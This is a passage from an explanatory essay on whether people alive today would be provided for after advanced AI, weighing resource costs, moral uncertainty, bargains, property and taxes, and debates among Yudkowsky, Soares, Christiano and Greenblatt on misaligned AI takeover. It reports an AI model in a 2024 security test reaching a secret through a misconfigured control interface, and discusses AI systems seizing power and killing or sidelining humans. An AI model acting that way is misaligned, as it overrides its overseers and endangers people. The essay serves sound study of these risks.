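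Uncertainty about which view is right is another reason to compromise. Suppose we score each policy from 0 to 1 on the utilitarian view and on the ordinary human view, using the logarithm for C's human score. B scores 1 on the utilitarian view and 0 on the human view, A scores close to 0 and 1, and C scores 0.9999 and 0.88. If we weight each score by the probability that its view is right, C has the highest average whenever the human view has a probability between about 1 in 8,800 and 89 percent.

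That calculation treats the best future as equally important on both views, and Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that this is legitimate. Around the 1920s, cosmologists began to realize that the reachable universe was over a billion times larger than they had thought. With this scoring, that discovery would have cut the influence of a proportional view on choices among smaller, familiar options to less than a billionth of what it had been, which seems absurd. On the methods they find more plausible, more is at stake on the proportional view. If both views are equally likely but more than about 8,800 times as much is at stake on the utilitarian one, B beats C.

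A smaller promise is easier to justify. If value to humans is logarithmic in resources, the lavish standard provides only 6 percent of the possible benefit to them, but it loses about 10^-10 of the value on the utilitarian view, even with a six-month delay to expansion. It would still be better than giving humans nothing if the utilitarian view had several hundred million times as much at stake as the logarithmic view.

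### Where today's agreement runs out

People with very different moral views now agree that health, wealth and freedom are good, partly, Forethought argues, because these things are useful for almost any goal. Once everyone has them, people will turn to what they value for its own sake, and advanced technology will let them pursue it much further. A life designed for the most pleasure might become a featureless state of bliss, with hardly any preferences left to satisfy, while a life designed to satisfy preferences would look completely different. Forethought compares these moral views to people who walk from the same place in slightly different directions and are still together after ten metres but far apart after 100 miles.

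Almost every view supports the basic parts of a promise to living people, which are health, security and company, and these take a few kilowatts per person. Views diverge over what to do with everything else. Moorhouse and MacAskill describe a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion happy, free people in and around the Solar System, with very little suffering. In an illustration, they give it 0.8 of the value of the best achievable future on views that put a ceiling on value, and 0.0001 on a view that doesn't. If value is proportional to the resources used, a flourishing society that filled the Milky Way would achieve one 20-billionth of the possible value. People who hold that proportional view could agree to the promise, because it takes so little, and still think that a civilization which did nothing more had wasted almost everything.

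This difference makes a bargain possible. Forethought suggests that people with common-sense views could have the Milky Way while total utilitarians took all the other reachable galaxies, and both would get nearly the best future they could hope for. The Milky Way gives off about a billionth of the starlight within reach, so the common-sense side's share would be 100,000 times smaller than what humans get under policy C. On the logarithmic scale, that share would still provide about 72 percent of the benefit of having everything.

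The bargain works because extra resources eventually add little for one side. If both sides wanted resources without limit, and each thought the other's use of them nearly worthless, neither would gain much from trade. When they bargain may therefore matter. Forethought suggests that people who bargained now might get most of what they want from goods they soon have enough of, such as a comfortable home. Once they were very rich, they would already have those goods, and their remaining wants might grow in proportion to resources, so a small share would no longer satisfy them.

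## Whether a small cost means the promise would be kept

A bargain protects living people only if they have something to offer or someone with power cares about them. The estimates so far show that keeping the promise would take only a small share of the cosmic endowment, but not that a civilization ought to make the promise or that anyone will make and keep it.

The promise is easier to justify if it takes only a small share of resources, because that weakens the main objection, that somebody else could use them better. Forethought also concludes that, since nobody knows which moral view is right, we should aim to satisfy the views that need only a small fraction of all resources to get a near-best future. That is a reason to make the promise, but the people in charge may not care about moral uncertainty, or about anyone's views except their own.

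Most of the argument over "will" concerns the case where AI systems have taken control from humans. This is the hardest case for the promise, because no human could then enforce it.

### Giving away seventy-seven dollars

Yudkowsky was answering people who expect a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, to leave Earth alone because the Solar System is so big. To leave Earth its sunlight, the owner of a Dyson swarm would have to give up about 4.5 × 10^-10 of the Sun's energy. The same fraction of Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune is $77, and Yudkowsky expects that Arnault would refuse if you asked him for it.

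He later explained that a low price gives nobody a reason to pay for something they don't want, and that he wasn't calling Arnault ungenerous. Random generosity wouldn't help much either, because Arnault could pay for only about 2.2 billion things at $77 each, and there are far more possible things to spend $77 on. A promise that takes 10^-29 of the endowment has the same problem on a larger scale, since it competes with every other project of that size.

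Selling something to the superintelligence may not work either. Ricardo's law of comparative advantage shows that two countries can both gain from trade even if one of them is better at making everything. In Yudkowsky's example, Freedonia needs 6 hours to make 10 hot dogs and 4 hours to make 15 buns, while Sylvania needs 10 hours for either batch. If each country makes 30 of both for itself, Freedonia works 26 hours and Sylvania 50. If Freedonia trades 30 extra buns for 15 of Sylvania's hot dogs, they work 25 and 45 hours, and each still has 30 of both.

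This arithmetic assumes that Sylvania continues to exist, and doesn't compare the gains from trading with it to the gains from taking its land. Horses could still work after cars arrived, but their work didn't always cover the cost of their hay, and some were slaughtered for glue. Human work might not cover the cost of keeping people alive either. A person in a space habitat uses as much energy as about 1,700 digital minds, so that person's work would have to be worth more than all of theirs combined.

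The argument also needs at least one AI system that wants all the sunlight. Yudkowsky expects one because if a company built an AI that went off to the woods with a solar panel and bothered nobody, the company would call it a failure and build another. He also cites a 2024 security test of OpenAI's model o1, in which the program it had to break into failed to start. The model found a misconfigured control interface, launched a new copy of the program and had it print the secret it was supposed to find. That shows persistence at an assigned task, which is very different from wanting all of a star's energy.

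Nate Soares points out in *But why would the AI kill us?* that an AI that could easily get its energy elsewhere could still use both the Sun and the biosphere. It might also have a motive unrelated to resources, because people who had built one superintelligence might build a competitor, and he thinks killing them would be easier than watching them forever. He accepts that an AI that liked having humans around would spare them, just as horses survived the car because some people like horses. But he thinks making an AI care about humans even a tiny bit is almost as hard as giving it the right goals altogether.

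### How much concern would be enough

Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, replied under Soares's post that the argument needed numbers. He guessed that killing everyone would give an AI between a billionth and a trillionth more resources. Even a slight preference for or against human survival would outweigh a gain that small. He wrote that most human societies would spend far more than a trillionth of what they have (about $100 a year for the whole world) on all sorts of minor aims, such as treating fictional characters well or not killing people they mostly don't care about.

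Keeping the promise would use up resources almost entirely through delay, and a month's delay loses about 1.5 × 10^-11 of the reachable galaxies, based on the delay calculations. An agent that values resources in proportion to their quantity would accept a month's delay if living people's welfare made up more than about one part in 70 billion of everything it valued. This threshold is within Christiano's range.

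Yudkowsky's conclusion therefore holds only if the AI cares less than that, or cares about something other than the people who actually exist. Soares thinks the second is likely. He thinks an AI might well care slightly about something resembling humans, but would then build an optimized imitation instead of keeping the originals. He compares this to people who set out to preserve nature and end up redesigning it to stop wild animals from suffering.

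Christiano's position requires an agent that cares a little about what existing people want for themselves. In another exchange with Soares, he argued that this kind of caring is ordinary, since someone who tries to help a weaker creature and finds that it hates the help usually tries something else. Humans are the only intelligent species we have observed, and they do care a little about weaker ones, so he finds it strange to be nearly certain that AI systems would care a million times less. Soares replied that there are many ways to care about weak creatures, and that most of them would not leave humans alive and well. One species is limited evidence, but this is a bigger problem for Yudkowsky and Soares than for Christiano, because they need the right kind of slight concern to be very unlikely, while he only needs it to be fairly common.

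Nobody has data that could settle whether AI systems that had seized power would keep people alive, but Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research has offered rough probabilities. He guessed there was about an 85 percent chance that they would have at least a small motive to do so, either because they cared or because someone else who cared would pay them. He gave such a motive about a 20 percent chance of failing anyway, which leaves roughly a 70 percent chance that it exists and works. A commenter on his post put the chance that such a motive exists at no more than 10 to 15 percent.

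Greenblatt's reasons why a small motive might fail would apply to human rulers too. An impatient ruler may be unwilling to accept even a month's delay. Powers in an industrial race may be unable to coordinate, so each would lose a lot by slowing down alone. A very small priority may also never get done. Greenblatt observes that people and organizations almost never do a good job on tiny aims that need few resources and are unrelated to the rest of their work. If he is right, the promise may even be slightly less likely to be kept because it requires so little, since nobody important would notice that it had lapsed.

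AI systems that care only slightly about people may also give them much less than a flourishing life. Greenblatt notes that such systems might boil the oceans and keep people in shelters, or scan people's brains and run them as software. He thinks the second option could take about a trillionth of all resources, while preserving Earth would probably take somewhat less than a billionth.

He expects about half of all living people to die if misaligned AI systems take over, partly from the fighting, with a 25 percent chance that nobody survives. In *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, Levin instead thinks there would be either relatively few deaths or extinction, because people would fight back. He puts expected deaths at about 89 percent.

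### Why abundance might prevent a fight

Christiano thinks conflict between AI systems is a more likely cause of human extinction than indifference. In a race, even a few days' head start can win one power a much larger share, so it might take resources from humans that it would leave alone in peacetime.

Drexler's case is that abundance makes such fights less attractive. In AI Prospects' *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, he returns to the two parties from his London talk and adds the risk of conflict. His essay gives no formula, but a simple one shows how the argument works. Suppose each party starts with half a unit and the total is about to grow by a factor G. One party can accept half of the new total, or try to take 90 percent. If the attempt fails, the growth never happens and that party still has its half unit. If it values resources by their logarithm, the attempt is worthwhile only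 when the chance of failure is below:

maximum risk = log2(1.8) ÷ log2(1.8 × G)

| Growth in total resources | Maximum risk, if value is logarithmic | Maximum risk, if value is proportional |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.5 times | 59 percent | 71 percent |
| 1,000 times | 8 percent | 44 percent |
| 3 × 10^31 times (today's energy use to the middle total) | 0.8 percent | 44 percent |

If the whole middle total is at stake, a party with logarithmic values should not accept even a 1 percent chance of ruin to get the larger share. A party that values every galaxy equally would accept a 44 percent chance of ruin, however much is at stake.

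AI Prospects concedes in a footnote that real people don't follow a logarithm either. On a logarithmic scale, going from $100,000 to $200,000 a year is worth as much as going from $100 million to $200 million, but most people would care much more about the first. This strengthens Drexler's argument, because people looking ahead from today's incomes would care even less about the difference between half and 90 percent of a vast total. He also says that abundance doesn't satisfy every want. People who want higher status than their neighbours may care less about it when everyone is rich, but he still considers the desire for power over others a problem.

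Under his argument, each party has a reason to be fair to others who could start a costly fight. Most of the 8.3 billion people alive today could not start one individually, so a few great powers could divide everything peacefully and leave them out. Peace would still help living people indirectly, because a power that isn't racing has less reason to take the little they need.

### A buyer for the reservation

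People with no power would do better if even a few powerful people cared about them. Forethought gives the example of a multi-millionaire who collects Roman coins with Julius Caesar's portrait. He may end up with most of them, despite owning a tiny part of the world's wealth, because he wants them more than other collectors do. In the same way, a group that cared about living people could trade with groups that didn't to get the resources reserved for the living.

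The buyers wouldn't need to be rich by the standards of the time. When it asks whether such trades could lead to a good future, Forethought considers minorities with as little as a millionth of total power. A millionth of the starlight in the middle total is 6 × 10^38 watts, about 7 × 10^22 times what the lavish standard requires. One sympathetic owner with a tiny fraction of that minority's holdings could provide for everyone. The buyers would also want resources close to Earth, which many other owners might happily swap for resources farther away.

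The deals work only if somebody enforces them. Forethought thinks superintelligence could make contracts iron-clad and the cost of arranging a trade very small compared with the gains. It also describes how trade could fail. If very few people hold power, it is less likely that any of them cares. If a majority decides, it can ban something that it doesn't value but that matters a great deal to a minority.

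Threats are a further problem, which Forethought admits it has not studied deeply. Somebody who doesn't care about animals could threaten to mistreat them to extort resources from somebody who does. Living people would be obvious targets for the same kind of threat. The more their protectors cared about them, the more an extortionist could demand, so keeping them safe could take far more resources than feeding and housing them.

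### Moons, taxes and property

If powerful people care, they can keep the promise through taxes, gifts or secure property. The 2026 dispute over ownership is partly about which of these would still exist.

Trammell and Patel argue that falling returns on capital have kept wealth from concentrating without limit. Hammers become less valuable when there aren't enough hands to use them, so when the rich accumulated more capital, returns fell and wages rose. Once robots can do all the work, this no longer happens, and nearly all income goes to whoever owns the robots. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or are in debt. The poorer half hold about half their wealth in real estate, mostly ordinary homes, which Trammell and Patel expect to gain little from automation. They see a global, steeply progressive tax on capital as essentially the only way to prevent extreme inequality, unless the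 rich become far more generous than they have ever been.

A tax meant to keep fortunes from growing more unequal would have to be heavy. Once a civilization had settled other stars, a tax that only funded the lavish standard would be too small for any owner to notice. Governments could therefore fail completely to control inequality and still keep the promise, as long as they could collect even a small tax.

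Scott Alexander's *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership* offers a worst case in which each person would get a moon from a donor like Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who has pledged to give away 10 percent of his wealth. A moon as massive as ours for every living person would take 6 × 10^29 tonnes, about one part in four million of the rock and metal in the Milky Way's stars, so a tenth of that material would be enough 400,000 times over. But Alexander doesn't predict this outcome. He describes oligarch capture as a "tiny shoreline" between annihilation and plenty for all. His argument also depends on donors keeping their pledges when they are immensely rich and nobody can force them to.

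Simon Lermen's *On Owning Galaxies* rejects the underlying assumption that today's property claims would still count. He argues that property rights depend on somebody with the force to uphold them, and notes that the Aztecs' wealth did not stop the Spanish from taking their gold. A much more capable AI could also persuade owners to sign everything away. Multiple AI systems might respect one another's claims and ignore human ones. In his view, even an AI that cared about humanity's interests would have no reason to preserve the distribution of wealth that existed when it took over. Zvi Mowshowitz, replying to Trammell and Patel on thezvi, made the related complaint that debates of this kind often rest on unstated assumptions.

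In the comments on Lermen's essay, Alexander agreed that property rights might not survive. He wrote that a misaligned AI would leave nobody with anything, and that an AI aligned with the moral good might redistribute all wealth. He also thought there was a strong possibility of an outcome in between, in which AI systems follow their developers' published rules and national law, and today's economy develops into the future one because nobody has time to replace it. Another commenter doubted that a company able to make its AI systems serve its own interests would keep to its published rules.

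What happens to property matters less to people who own almost nothing than to investors. An AI that redistributed wealth for everyone's good would presumably give them decent lives without any deed or share certificate. If property survived, they would need the tax or the gift, because they would have little of their own to protect. If the AI were indifferent to people, neither shares in today's companies nor a promise would be worth much.

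### Holding to it for ten billion years

The fraction also leaves out the cost of making the promise last. If it has the same small chance q of failing each year, the chance that it survives t years is:

chance of lasting = (1 − q)^t

If the promise had a one in 10,000 chance of failing each year, which would be excellent for a human institution, it would have an even chance of failing within about 6,900 years. To have a 90 percent chance of lasting ten billion years, it would need a yearly chance of failure of about one in 100 billion. Backups could make that easier. If the promise failed only when three independent guardians broke down in the same year, each guardian could have a yearly chance of failure of about 2 in 10,000. But guardians with the same design or maker would tend to fail together.

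Guarding against ordinary crime would take little power. One commenter under Soares's post estimated that several superintelligent police officers per person would use little energy compared with a human body. At 20 watts each, five officers would use 100 watts, a ten-thousandth of the lavish standard. They could also stop people from building a rival superintelligence, the risk that made Soares think an AI would not leave humans alone. The harder problem is the loss of freedom. Promising someone a flourishing life with five permanent police officers is different from promising one without them, and energy figures don't measure that difference.

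Protection from a stronger power could take far more resources, because the amount needed depends on the attacker's strength, not on how many people need protecting. Suppose a defender needs a thousandth of the attacker's resources, and the attacker controls 1 percent of the endowment. Defence would then take 10^-5 of the endowment, about 24 orders of magnitude more than the lavish standard takes from the middle total. Nobody knows the real ratio. Drexler says defence can be stable even when resources are very unequal, but he leaves the argument for another time and calls for more work on it.

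If he is wrong, living people would have to rely on rules that the strong enforce among themselves. Extending such rules to one small region near Earth would take few extra resources, but the strong would have to choose to do it. People have the best chance of getting that choice written into the rules while others still need their work, their votes or their consent. Forethought notes that the result of any bargain depends on who holds power at the time and on what happens if the parties fail to agree. After full automation, the rest of the economy could carry on without most people, so their refusal to cooperate would no longer be much of a threat.
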